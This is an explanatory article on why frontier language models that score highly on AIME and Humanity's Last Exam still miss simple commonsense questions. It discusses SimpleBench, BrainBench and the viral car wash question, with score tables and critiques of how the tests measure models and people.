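# Why language models that excel at AIME and Humanity's Last Exam still fail simple commonsense questions

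## What do AIME, Humanity's Last Exam and commonsense tests ask?

A large language model, or model for short, is a program that developers train first to predict text and then to answer questions and carry out tasks. People usually compare models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with a rule for scoring the answers. Scores on benchmarks of contest mathematics and specialist knowledge have risen very fast since 2024. The most capable models, known as frontier models, now solve nearly every problem in an American mathematics contest for strong secondary-school students, but they still get some questions wrong that almost any adult gets right. Researchers call this unevenness "jaggedness". It makes test scores hard to interpret, because people tend to assume that anyone who can solve hard problems can also solve easy ones.

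The American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) is a contest whose problems get harder as the paper goes on. The first problem on the first paper of 2025 was to find the sum of all whole-number bases *b* greater than 9 in which the number written 17 divides the number written 97. In base *b*, "17" means *b* + 7 and "97" means 9*b* + 7. Since 9*b* + 7 = 9(*b* + 7) − 56, the first number divides the second exactly when *b* + 7 divides 56. The base is above 9, so *b* + 7 is above 16, and the only divisors of 56 that large are 28 and 56. That leaves *b* = 21 and *b* = 49, which add up to 70. As the opening problem, this is easy by the contest's standards, though many adults would not know how to begin.

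The everyday question comes from *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), which showed models a picture of coffee mugs and asked how many of those at the front had no steam rising from them. The answer is four, but several models from more than one company got it wrong. Such failures are now occasional. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the benchmark's 544 elementary prompts correctly on a single attempt. But a person who can solve the problem about bases would not expect to get the mug question wrong even occasionally.

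### The two exams

Each AIME paper has 15 problems and a time limit of three hours, and contestants may not use calculators. Every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, with no credit for partial work. This format suits machine testing because a program can mark answers by simple comparison, and a blind guess has only a one in a thousand chance of being right. The organisers set two papers a year, so the "AIME 2025" benchmark has 30 problems. Each problem is therefore worth more than three percentage points, and a gap of that size between two models on a single run means little.

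Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) is larger and far more specialised than AIME. The Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, and Scale AI, a company that supplies data for training models, released it in early 2025, when frontier models already scored above 90% on older tests of academic knowledge. In *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*, published in 2026, the two organisations and the HLE Contributors Consortium describe 2,500 questions in more than a hundred subjects, written by nearly 1,000 contributors, most of them professors, researchers or holders of graduate degrees. Mathematics makes up 41% of the questions, biology and medicine 11%, and computer science 10%. About 14% of the questions require the model to understand an image. About 24% are multiple choice, with at least five options, and the rest require a short exact answer.

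One question in Humanity's Last Exam asks how many paired tendons a particular small bone in a hummingbird supports. Another gives a verse of Psalm 104 in Hebrew and asks which syllables end in a consonant, according to recent scholarship on one medieval tradition of pronunciation. Contributors had to write precise, unambiguous questions that were difficult to look up. The organisers then kept only questions that several frontier models of the time had failed, which nearly guaranteed low initial scores.

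### How a model produces an answer

A model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes a score *z* for every token in its vocabulary, and a standard formula turns the scores into probabilities:

*p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ / *T*) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ / *T*)

The software draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text. It repeats this until the model produces a token that marks the end. Because of this random draw, called sampling, the same prompt can give different answers. An early token can also set a line of argument that later tokens follow.

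The temperature, *T*, controls how much the draw favours the most likely tokens. Suppose that at *T* = 1 a model gives 80% to a token that leads to the right answer and 20% to one that leads to a wrong answer. At *T* = 0.7 the split becomes about 88% to 12%. SimpleBench, a multiple-choice test of everyday reasoning, runs most models at that temperature. It also restricts each draw to the most likely tokens that together hold 95% of the probability (top-p). Both tokens in the example would remain available, so the model would still go wrong about one time in eight. SimpleBench reports the average of five runs, which reduces the effect of chance.

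Most frontier models also write intermediate text, called "reasoning", before they answer. Reasoning effort is how much of this text a model may produce. DeepLearning.AI's *Behold Mythos!* lists five settings, from low to max, for Claude Fable 5, a 2026 Anthropic model. The top setting is slow. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests models independently, reports in *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* that the first token of an answer takes nearly four minutes to appear.

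More reasoning usually helps, up to a point. The HLE consortium found that the accuracy of several reasoning models on the exam rose steadily with each doubling of output length up to about 16,000 tokens, then fell. The extra text may not have caused the drop, since models may write more when a question is too hard for them.

Published scores tend to come from the high end of this range. The results table in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the launch page for its September 2026 model, lists the best score across all effort levels. Someone who types a quick question into a chat window may get a much lower setting, and so weaker performance than the published scores suggest.

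### The course of the scores

Language models scored highly on AIME before they did on the other tests. In September 2024 OpenAI announced o1, a model trained to reason at length, and reported that it solved 74% of the 2024 AIME problems on one attempt. GPT-4o, the company's general-purpose model at the time, solved 12%. In August 2025 OpenAI reported 94.6% for GPT-5 on the 2025 papers, without tools, and in December 2025 it reported 100% for GPT-5.2. Past papers and their solutions circulate online, so the models may have recalled some of the answers.

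By the end of 2025, the best models scored so high on AIME that it no longer separated them, a state called saturation. OpenAI left AIME out of its September 2026 results and instead gave a score on FrontierMath Tier 4, a much harder set of mathematics problems, where GPT-6 Astra reached 97.6%. Artificial Analysis also does not include AIME among the nine tests it combines into its general ranking.

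HLE has lasted longer. The first version of *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti et al., 2025) said it was plausible that models would pass 50% by the end of 2025. Without tools, the leading models passed 50% in 2026.

Whether a model takes Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) with or without tools matters a good deal. *Humanity's Last Exam*, a web page on the testing of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, describes one condition in which the model could only reason and another in which it could also search the web, open pages and run code. The testers blocked sources known to discuss HLE, had a second model check the transcripts for looked-up answers, and marked the confirmed cases wrong. Zoom's *Humanity's Last Exam Leaderboard for Agents with Tools* notes that scores on the full exam also get confused with scores on its text-only part.

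Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese laboratory Moonshot, has the highest score with tools in the table below, at 70.0%. LLM Reference's *HLE With Tools* takes this score from Moonshot's launch table of October 2026.

| Model | Date of score | Without tools | With tools | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | early 2025 | 2.7% | – | HLE consortium |
| o1 | early 2025 | 8.0% | – | HLE consortium |
| GPT-5 | second half of 2025 | 25.3% | – | HLE consortium |
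| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | November 2025 | about 38% | – | Google |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 2026 | 56.8% | 64.7% | *Humanity’s Last Exam* |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | September 2026 | 60.9% | 65.0% | Anthropic; OpenAI |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | – | 57.2% | OpenAI |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | October 2026 | – | 70.0% | LLM Reference |

Artificial Analysis' *Humanity's Last Exam Benchmark Leaderboard* tests every model by the same procedure on the 2,158 text-only questions, with one answer per question. Claude Fable 5 scores 55.5% and Claude Opus 5 scores 54.9%. The firm's ranking now uses a version called HLE-Diamond. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 led on HLE-Diamond in November 2026 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra came second.

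Models score at the top of the scale on AIME, but the best still miss three or four in ten HLE questions. Some of those misses occur because the official answer is wrong. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026), a study of how models reason through physics problems, examined 99 HLE questions and found 16 whose official answer was incorrect or physically impossible. The sample included only text-only physics questions that needed several steps of reasoning, so the rate may be quite different in other subjects. Still, these errors suggest that a perfect score is neither likely nor desirable.

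GPT-4o scored 2.7% on Humanity's Last Exam, even though the organisers had removed questions that the models of the day could answer. The HLE consortium attributes such low scores to noise, because a model that fails a question on one attempt sometimes guesses the right answer on the next. Small differences near the bottom of the scale are therefore weak evidence of progress.

The consortium also asked each model to rate its confidence from 0% to 100%, and compared these ratings with the share of answers that were right. The root-mean-square gap between the two was 89 percentage points for GPT-4o and 50 for GPT-5. Both models often gave wrong answers with high confidence.

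### What the exams leave out

HLE's rules barred open-ended questions and questions that depended on subjective interpretation, and AIME has neither. The exams therefore don't test the judgement needed to decide whether a letter is tactful or which of two reasonable plans is better. Both also try to state every condition that matters. The AIME problem about bases specifies exactly which values of *b* are allowed, and HLE's reviewers should have rejected any question that relied on an unstated assumption. A score from one attempt per question also doesn't show how consistently a model answers correctly. A model that gets a question right nine times in ten will usually receive the same mark for it as a model that always gets it right.

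Common sense is the knowledge of objects, people, goals and time that speakers leave unstated because they expect everyone to have it. A person who mentions leaving soup on the stove to answer the phone does not add that the soup kept heating during the call. Someone who asks whether to walk or drive to a car wash does not explain that the car has to get there too. The computer scientist John McCarthy made common sense a goal for artificial intelligence in his 1959 paper *Programs with Common Sense*. He wrote that a program would have it if it could work out for itself the immediate consequences of what it was told and what it already knew.

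Tests of this ability vary more than the exams do. SimpleBench has more than 200 questions on space and time, social situations, and wording designed to mislead. Humanity's First Exam (HFE) ranges more widely, and most of it does not test common sense in McCarthy's sense. Kelly and colleagues place only 16 of its 544 prompts under "commonsense and physical reasoning". Others involve counting, simple arithmetic, or following an instruction about format. The question about the mugs is mainly a test of looking carefully. These prompts are all simple questions, meaning that most adults answer them correctly without special knowledge. A model can fail one for reasons unrelated to what people leave unsaid.

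The term "jagged" for the uneven abilities of AI comes from two sources. Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues wrote of a "jagged technological frontier" in 2023, after an experiment in which GPT-4 improved management consultants' work on many tasks but made them less likely to reach the right answer on a task chosen to be beyond its abilities. In 2024 Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, used "jagged intelligence" for models that solve hard problems but struggle to tell whether 9.11 or 9.9 is larger. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* that Ethan Mollick, one of Dell'Acqua's co-authors, described Claude Fable 5.2 as "jagged AGI" (artificial general intelligence) in November 2026.

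## How often do models fail simple written questions?

The failure rate depends heavily on the questions. The best models rarely miss the elementary prompts that Kelly and colleagues collected, but SimpleBench's questions contain deliberate traps, and the best model in September 2026 still got about one in seven wrong. Two years earlier, the best model got more than half wrong. It is no longer clear whether people do better than the best models on SimpleBench.

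### SimpleBench

SimpleBench has 213 multiple-choice questions with six options each, so random guessing scores about 17%. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, reproduces the standard instructions on its SimpleBench page. They tell the model that it is an expert at reasoning who always picks the most realistic answer, and ask it to think step by step before choosing a letter. The word "realistic" is a fairly strong hint that the obvious calculation may not lead to the right answer. Most of the questions are kept private so that the answers don't end up in training data, but ten have been published.

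In one of the ten questions, from SimpleBench's *Try Yourself*, Beth puts whole ice cubes in a frying pan. She adds four at the start of the first minute, five at the start of the second, an unstated number at the start of the third and none in the fourth. While the pan was frying a crispy egg, she added an average of five cubes per minute. How many whole ice cubes are in the pan at the end of the third minute? The copy stored on Weights & Biases, a platform for machine-learning experiments, lists the answer choices as 30, 0, 20, 10, 11 and 5.

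The question looks like an algebra problem. If *x* cubes go in at the start of the third minute and the average covers all four minutes, then (4 + 5 + *x* + 0) / 4 = 5, which gives *x* = 11 and a total of 20. Both numbers are among the options, which seems to confirm the calculation, so the solver picks 20. The correct answer is 0, because a pan that is frying an egg melts ice. Artificial Analysis' *Public Simple Bench Questions* explains that the cubes "likely melted". Eleven cubes might not melt completely in one minute, so the answer also depends on the word "whole".

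In other questions, the catch is in the description of a scene. A man brushing his teeth alone in a bathroom sees a light bulb fall on a bald man in the mirror. The question asks whether he should text the bald man an apology, but the bald man is his own reflection. Another question changes the old riddle of two sisters, one truthful and one a liar, who know the way to a treasure. Here one sister "always speaks mistruths" and the other "always lies", so the solver can ask either one which path leads to the treasure and take the other path. The usual solution, asking one sister what the other would say and taking the opposite path, would send the solver the wrong way.

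Early scores were very low. In late 2025, the SimpleBench leaderboard listed GPT-4o at 17.8%, hardly better than guessing, and the smaller GPT-4o mini at 10.7%. Guessing would rarely produce a score that low on 213 questions, so the wrong options must have misled the model, as 20 does in the question about the ice cubes.

The same leaderboard contains some of the clearest evidence that one model can beat another at contest mathematics and still do worse at everyday reasoning. OpenAI reported in January 2025 that o3-mini, a small model trained to reason at length, solved 87% of the 2024 AIME problems at high effort, but it scored 22.8% on SimpleBench at the same setting. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet of October 2024 solved 16% of the same AIME problems and scored 41.4% on SimpleBench. SimpleBench's creators hypothesised that optimising GPT-4o for mathematics and coding had harmed its broader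 reasoning. Model size may also matter, since the "mini" models all did badly.

The table shows the best SimpleBench score over time, with GPT-4o for comparison. The figures up to November 2025 come from SimpleBench's leaderboard. Doroshenko, who publishes a digest of benchmark results, reported in June 2026 that Claude Fable 5 had overtaken Gemini 3.1 Pro. The last figure comes from a review of SimpleBench results by the browser company Tabbit, which describes a snapshot of the leaderboard from 8 September 2026.

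| Model | Date | SimpleBench score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | August 2024 | 17.8% |
| o1-preview | September 2024 | 41.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | June 2025 | 62.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | November 2025 | 76.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | first half of 2026 | 79.6% |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 81.9% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | September 2026 | 86.6% |

Newer models did not always score higher. GPT-5.1 scored 53.2% at high effort, below the older GPT-5's 56.7%, a difference of only seven or eight questions. In the September snapshot, GPT-6 Astra Pro scored 0.1 points below Claude Fable 5.1, and the ordinary GPT-6 Astra scored 83.6%. The snapshot predates Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which came out in November.

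Lower figures for some of these models also circulate. A table on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data, gives Gemini 3 Pro 71.68% where the official score is 76.4%. This looks like a second measurement, but it matches the official score after a standard correction for guessing:

corrected score = (score − 1/6) / (1 − 1/6)

GPT-4o scores about 1% on SimpleBench after a correction that sets blind guessing to zero and leaves a perfect score at 100%. Epoch AI takes its SimpleBench results directly from the official site, so they are not an independent check.

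### The human baseline

SimpleBench's human baseline, the score people got on the same questions, is 83.7% and comes from nine people. The benchmark's home page, titled *Where Everyday Human Reasoning Still Surpasses Frontier Models*, long presented that figure as proof that ordinary people beat every model tested. By 21 November 2026, the page showed the words "Still Surpasses" in the title struck through, along with the sentence claiming that people outperformed every model.

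The nine participants were native English speakers with at least secondary-school mathematics. According to Tabbit's account, each answered 25 questions picked at random. That makes 225 answers to 213 questions, or about one human answer per question, which is too few to show which questions people find hard. If all 225 answers were independent, the standard error of the average would be

√(0.837 × 0.163 / 225) ≈ 0.025

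and the 95% confidence interval would run from about 79% to 89%. But the answers are not independent, since each person gave 25 of them and some people are better at such puzzles than others. Suppose that people's underlying ability varies with a standard deviation of ten percentage points. With only nine people, the interval then widens to roughly 74% to 93%.

The top five models in the September snapshot all score within even the narrower range. Claude Fable 5.1 leads the nine people by about six questions, and the earlier human lead over Claude Fable 5 was about four. Neither result shows whether people in general do better or worse than the best models. The comparison with the 2024 models is much more reliable, because no plausible error in the baseline would lower the human score to 42%.

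An early page by Philip, who created the benchmark and presents the channel AI Explained, said that English speakers could score above 90%, but the people tested missed about one question in six on average. By that measure the questions are still simple, though several take careful reading, and many adults in a hurry would get the one about Beth's ice cubes wrong.

According to *A suite of LMs comprehend puzzle statements as well or better*, researchers who had claimed that models misunderstand short puzzle statements also overestimated people and underestimated the models. People and the weaker models had trouble with the same items, which invited an inference that might not be appropriate.

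### BrainBench

*BrainBench* (Tang, 2026), a smaller test from March 2026, sorts failures by the mistake each question invites. Tang wrote 100 questions, five in each of 20 categories, and gave them to four Claude models and four GPT models. The models received each question separately, without instructions or examples, and answered in their own words. Another model judged whether each answer was correct.

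In one question, the user's boat needs repair, the repair dock is 100 metres along the shore, and the choice is between walking and sailing there. The intended answer is to sail, because the boat has to be at the dock. In another, the user's internet connection is down, and the choice is between calling the provider and googling the troubleshooting steps, which would require the failed connection. Tang took the idea for the first category from a question about driving to a car wash, which most of the 53 models tested by the company Opper AI got wrong.

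Tang describes ten runs per question, but the reported totals, such as 241 correct answers out of 300, imply three. The table gives each model's accuracy in English, the share of questions it got right on every run, and its accuracy on a Chinese translation.

| Model | English | Right on every run | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, extended thinking | 80.3% | 74.0% | 80.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 77.3% | 71.0% | 83.3% |
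| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 76.7% | 69.0% | 73.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 74.3% | 58.0% | 69.7% |
| GPT-5.4, extended thinking | 74.0% | 64.0% | 65.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 70.7% | 63.0% | 70.7% |
| GPT-4o | 39.7% | 27.0% | 37.0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 39.7% | 24.0% | 32.3% |

The difference between GPT-4o's and GPT-5.4's scores is large enough to trust. The ranking of the newer models is much less certain, because a six-point difference between two of them equals six questions.

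The two hardest categories had an average accuracy of 40% across the eight models. One contains questions like the boat question, where the person has to bring an object along. The other concerns what a person can see from a given position. GPT-4o got every question in both categories wrong on every run. A coin toss between walking and sailing would be correct half the time, so Tang's description of 40% as "near chance" is not quite right. A model that always chooses walking is choosing systematically, for a bad reason. This better fits Tang's own explanation that the model gives the advice that is usually right, since walking is sensible for most short trips.

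Models scored highest, at 95%, in the category on exponential growth. Tang suggests that their training data included many examples of it, such as the puzzle in which lily pads double in number every day until they cover a pond. A person who had never seen that puzzle might well find it harder than the question about the boat.

Letting the models reason first (extended thinking) raised accuracy by only about three points for both GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. It helped most with remarks whose intended meaning differs from their literal one, but seemed to hurt in some other categories. GPT-5.4 lost 27 points on questions about everyday physics, and Claude Opus 4.6 lost 20 points on questions that depend on the scope of a word. Tang concludes that models can reason their way from a correct first answer to a wrong one. That may happen, but the evidence is weak. Each category has five questions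 with three runs each, so a 20-point loss is three answers, which could all come from a single question.

The questions were translated into Chinese to test whether the failures come from English phrasing. Average accuracy fell only from 66.6% in English to 64.0% in Chinese, so most of the difficulty remained after translation. Claude Opus 4.6 without extended thinking did better in Chinese than in English, and its 83.3% in Chinese was the highest score in either language.

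All eight models answered ten of the questions correctly every time, and no model ever answered three others correctly. Tang treats these three as blind spots that the models share, but their official answers could also be doubtful. Even the boat question is arguable, since a boat in need of repair may not be fit to sail, and its owner could reasonably walk over to arrange a tow. Tang designed the questions so that an average adult would answer within seconds, but did not test them on people. Without those results, we can't tell whether the three questions are flawed or how the best model's 80% compares with human performance.

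### Earlier tests of common sense

On several earlier tests, people started far ahead of models, but models later matched or beat them. In 2012 Hector Levesque, Ernest Davis and Leora Morgenstern proposed the Winograd Schema Challenge, a set of paired sentences in which changing one word changes what a pronoun refers to. In "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it's too big", "it" is the trophy, but if "big" becomes "small", "it" is the suitcase. Grammar doesn't determine which object "it" refers to, so Levesque and his colleagues expected a machine to need knowledge of trophies and suitcases. In a 2016 contest with similar questions, the best program was right 58% of the time. Three years later Keisuke Sakaguchi and colleagues trained a language model on a large new collection of such sentences, and it solved 90% of the original schemas. In 2022 Davis, Morgenstern and other researchers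 wrote a paper titled *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge*.

SWAG, a test from 2018, stayed difficult for models for a much shorter time. Each question described an everyday situation and gave four continuations, from which the model had to choose the most plausible. The best model at its release scored below 60%, and within months Google's BERT reached 86%, slightly above the score of a human expert. *Recent Advances in Natural Language Inference* (2019), a survey of language benchmarks, notes that the tests on which machines beat people tended to have relatively low human scores. It adds that researchers can raise the human score by pooling the answers of several crowd workers. The gap between people and models therefore depends partly on how researchers measure human performance, as it does for SimpleBench.

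In 2019 Rowan Zellers and colleagues replaced their SWAG benchmark with HellaSwag. They used a program to write false endings and kept the ones that fooled other models, even if people found them absurd. People scored about 96%, and the best model scored 47%. In March 2023 OpenAI reported that GPT-4 scored 95.3%, which left HellaSwag saturated. But it was doubtful that HellaSwag measured common sense well, because GPT-4 Turbo, a later version of GPT-4, scored 25.1% on SimpleBench.

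In *Alice in Wonderland* (June 2024), Marianna Nezhurina and colleagues asked models questions of this form: Alice has *N* brothers and *M* sisters, so how many sisters does Alice's brother have? The answer is *M* + 1, because Alice is also his sister, but it is tempting to answer *M*. GPT-4o, the best model they tested, was right about two-thirds of the time. Claude 3 Opus was right less than half the time, and several models with good scores on standard benchmarks were almost never right. Many models defended their wrong answers with confident explanations.

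The researchers also changed the numbers of brothers and sisters, which leaves the reasoning the same, yet success rates varied widely between versions. Adding a third brother would not confuse someone who understood the family relationships. Models trained to reason at length, from o1 onwards, did far better on the basic question, but their results still varied between versions of a harder puzzle about Alice's wider family.

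### General improvement or practice on known failures

When models stop failing a famous question, they may have become better at reasoning in general, or they may have learned that question and others like it. The sibling question has been all over the internet since 2024, so a correct answer to it is now weak evidence of better general reasoning. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* finds that models now reach near-top scores within months on tests meant to last for years, which is consistent with either explanation.

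The gains on SimpleBench are harder to attribute to memorised answers. Most of its questions are private, yet the best score doubled between o1-preview and Claude Fable 5.1. BrainBench's questions were new in March 2026, and GPT-5.4 still beat GPT-4o on them by 31 points. If developers had only corrected models' answers to individual questions, the difference on a new set should have been smaller.

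Practice could still explain part of the improvement. Tang drew the 20 categories from failures others had already reported, and developers read the same reports. A company can train a model on thousands of invented trick questions without ever seeing SimpleBench, and the model may then learn to look for a catch. That skill might not help with ordinary requests that give no sign of a trick. HellaSwag gives reason for caution, because near-human scores on one style of question carried over poorly to another.

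On balance, the gain looks real and appears to extend beyond the questions developers knew about, though how far is uncertain. To find out, researchers would have to give newly written questions to old models, new models and a large group of people at the same time, with plain questions mixed in among the tricky ones. They could also vary the details of each question, as Nezhurina and colleagues did, since a model that has only learned a known answer should do worse when the details change.

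## Why did most models advise walking to the car wash?

The car wash question that inspired BrainBench's boat problem comes from a February 2026 Mastodon post by a user named Kévin. He wrote that he wanted to wash his car and that the car wash was 50 metres away, then asked whether to walk or drive. All four chatbots he tried recommended walking, as Jo recounts in *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (2026). The right answer is to drive, because the car has to be at the car wash to be cleaned.

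The message gives the purpose of the trip and the distance, but doesn't say that the car has to come too. A model has to infer this despite the habit of advising people to walk when the distance is short, which Tang blamed for the boat answers.

### Opper's test of 53 models

Within days Opper, a company that sells software for accessing many models through one connection, asked 53 models the question. The models received no system prompt (standing instructions from a developer). They had to choose "drive" or "walk" and give their reasoning. Wunderlich reports in *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models* that 11 models chose driving and 42 chose walking on a single run.

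Opper then ran the question ten more times on each model. Only five models were right every time, which is the kind of consistency pass^k measures. They were Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash, Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite and Grok-4. Another 33 were never right, and the remaining 15 varied; GPT-5, for example, chose driving seven times. General ability does not fully explain which models passed, since Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, a small and fairly old model, was always right, while the much stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro was right four times.

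Ten runs give only a rough estimate for any one model. A model that answers correctly a quarter of the time still has about a 6% chance of missing all ten, so a few of the 33 may sometimes answer correctly. A single run is even less reliable. Sonar, from the search company Perplexity, recommended driving on the first run and walking on all ten that followed.

Most of the wrong answers justified walking as quicker, cheaper and better for the environment. Some mentioned the need to drive the car into the wash but still recommended walking. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote that driving might make sense "if you need to drive the car into the car wash anyway", and Claude Opus 4.5 suggested that the user "walk to the car wash, then drive your car through the wash". Some answers were right for bad reasons. On the first run, Sonar and Sonar Pro recommended driving on the grounds that walking burns calories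 and that producing the food to replace them pollutes more than a 50-metre drive. In the later runs, Sonar made the same argument but recommended walking.

Opper has a commercial interest in a high failure rate, because Wunderlich's article recommends the company's own tools for adding context to prompts. But Opper published the data from every run, and independent researchers have since found the same failure.

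### How distance and purpose affect the answer

If the models understood that the car had to be there, the distance would not matter. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, tested this on seven open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Running the models themselves let the researchers read the probability of each answer directly instead of counting sampled replies. They computed a score

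*s* = log *p*(walk) − log *p*(drive)

which is positive when the model favours walking. A score of 2.2 makes "walk" about nine times as likely as "drive".

When the car wash was 100 metres away, six of the seven models favoured walking in all six phrasings of the prompt. Their average scores ranged from 2.2 to 13.8, where 13.8 means odds of about a million to one in favour of walking. These models did almost as badly when the errand was filling the tank or replacing a flat tyre, and they got only 9 of 108 prompts right across all three errands.

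Li and colleagues then varied the distance to the car wash from 10 metres to 100 kilometres. They did the same for a coffee shop, where walking is the right choice if the shop is near. The table shows the scores at 10 metres and the shortest tested distance at which each model favoured driving.

| Model | Coffee, score at 10 m | Car wash, score at 10 m | Coffee, drives from | Car wash, drives from |
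|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | +26.7 | +12.8 | 10 km | 1 km |
| Qwen3-8B | +13.8 | +5.0 | 1 km | 200 m |
| Qwen3-14B | +17.8 | +11.8 | 3 km | 500 m |
| Qwen3-32B | +8.4 | +4.9 | 5 km | 2 km |
| Qwen3.5-27B | +6.1 | +2.4 | 3 km | 1 km |
| GPT-OSS-20B | +4.6 | +2.7 | never | 3 km |
| GPT-OSS-120B | +0.9 | −2.1 | 500 m | 10 m |

For each model the car-wash scores fell with distance in much the same way as the coffee scores, but from a lower starting point. Roughly,

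*s*(car wash, *d*) ≈ *s*(coffee, *d*) + *δ*

where *d* is the distance and *δ* is a negative number, between −2.0 and −10.1 depending on the model. So the purpose of the trip did affect the answer. It acted as one more consideration in favour of driving, and at short range the preference for walking outweighed it.

GPT-OSS-120B favoured driving to the car wash at every distance because it had little preference for walking to begin with, even for coffee ten metres away. Li and colleagues conclude that it weighs distance and purpose in the same way as the other six models. The slope of its scores is weak evidence for that, since a person who understood the problem would also feel surer about driving at ten kilometres than at ten metres. The six models that changed their answer are much better evidence. GPT-OSS-120B probably would not do well in ordinary use, since it chose driving in only one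 of ten runs in Opper's test, where it wrote out its reasoning.

To find out which words mattered, Li and colleagues replaced either the phrase about distance or the phrase about the goal. Changing the distance phrase moved every model towards driving, while changing the goal phrase had smaller effects that varied in direction. When the replacements were opposites ("100km away", "buy a coffee"), the distance phrase had 9 to 38 times the effect of the goal phrase in the six failing models. With vaguer replacements, the ratio was between 1.2 and 19. Because the ratio depended on the replacement, they treat the result as only a rough ranking.

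The weakness isn't limited to questions about cars. On 142 everyday questions with a hidden condition, 14 models averaged 84%, but only 62% when the condition was that some object had to be at the destination. The researchers also wrote scenarios in three versions, each with a misleading cue of a different strength. For example, the car wash was "literally 50 meters" away in one version and about two miles away in another. Accuracy rose from 70% with the strongest cue to 84% with the weakest. *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) reports a related effect in 12 models, which overlooked impossible steps in a task more often when the prompt contained more irrelevant numbers.

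### Reasoning before the answer and after it

Jo, an independent researcher who works on an interview-coaching program, noticed that the program recommended driving but chatbots on their own did not. To find out why, Jo tested parts of the program's prompt separately on Claude Sonnet 4.5, with 20 runs each. Without added instructions, the model was never right. When instructed to set out the situation, the task, the action and the result in that order, it was right 17 times.

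The "task" line seems to have made the difference. In all 17 correct answers, the model had written that the task was to get the car to the car wash, while in the three wrong ones it had written about getting the person there. Once the model has identified the car as the thing to move, it can easily conclude that the user should drive. Providing facts helped much less, with a profile saying that the user was at home and that the car, a Honda Civic, was in the driveway producing six right answers in 20.

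A follow-up, *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (Jo, 2026), found that Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered correctly in all 100 runs with the same four-step instruction. With that instruction inside the coaching program's full prompt of more than 60 lines, the model was right in none of 20 runs with one user profile and six of 20 with another. Jo thinks directives in the long prompt, such as "Lead with specifics", made the model commit to an answer too early. One reply opened with "Short answer: Walk." and then correctly reasoned that the car had to be there. Jo's explanation is plausible, but the long prompt also cast the model as a job candidate and added many other rules, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of answering before reasoning.

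The four-step instruction does not help every model. In *Committed Before Reasoning* (Jo, 2026), Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model, was wrong on every run with the instruction, compared with 85% of runs with the bare question. Longer reasoning did not help it either. With a limit of 4,096 tokens, the model recommended walking in 85% to 100% of its replies, depending on the prompt. Longer reasoning had at first seemed to help, but Jo found that many of those replies had reached a limit of 1,024 tokens before giving any answer.

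Jo also looked for signs that Qwen3-8B had settled on an answer before writing it, using a second model trained to answer questions about the numbers that a model computes internally. Just before Qwen3-8B stated its choice, the second model gave "walk" as the answer for 15 of 22 replies, compared with 4 of 23 readings taken from unrelated text. It also gave "walk" for five of the six replies that ended in "drive". This fits the idea that walking is the default and that reasoning occasionally overturns it late. But the sample is small, and the method is sensitive to how the question is asked. Even on text that already contained the answer "walk", the second model identified it in only 2 of 16 cases when Jo asked an open question, and in 11 when Jo offered it the two options.

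Reasoning appears to help larger models more. *The Carwash Test, Part II* (Horrocks, 2026) tested a similar question in consumer apps in May 2026, once per setting. GPT-5.2, GPT-5.3 and GPT-5.5 were right with reasoning switched on and wrong with it off, while GPT-5.4 was wrong both ways. Claude Opus 4.7 was right, and Alibaba's Qwen3.6-Plus was wrong in all three modes. About a week earlier, in late April, DeepSeek R1 had reached the correct answer in its reasoning, then abandoned it after taking the question for a riddle. Models make the same mistake with altered classic puzzles. R1 answered correctly in May.

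Single runs like these can be misleading. Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered correctly in Horrocks's test, but in the blog post *The Car Wash Test* it first defended walking and changed its answer only in its third reply.

### Newer models and paired questions

By the time researchers tested newer models, the question was famous. Marina Danilevsky, a research scientist at IBM, says in the company's *The viral “car wash” LLM challenge doesn’t mean what you think* that people can no longer use it to trick models because "It's been learned." But a model could learn merely to recommend driving whenever a car wash comes up. It would then also recommend driving to someone who only wanted to buy a gift card there.

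Li and colleagues designed a test that distinguishes understanding from this kind of caution. They wrote 100 pairs of everyday questions in which a small change removes the hidden condition and reverses the right answer. For example, changing "couch" to "lamp" makes the item light enough to carry home on foot. In July 2026 they gave both versions of each question to ten models, seven times each. The table shows how often six of those models, and the human raters who checked the questions, chose the more demanding option, such as driving.

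| | Condition applies (should choose it) | Condition removed (should not) | Object must be at the destination (should choose it) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99% | 12% | 96% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99% | 17% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 18% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% | 23% | 69% |
| GPT-5.4 | 92% | 31% | 47% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 80% | 39% | 28% |
| Human raters | 96% | 10% | – |

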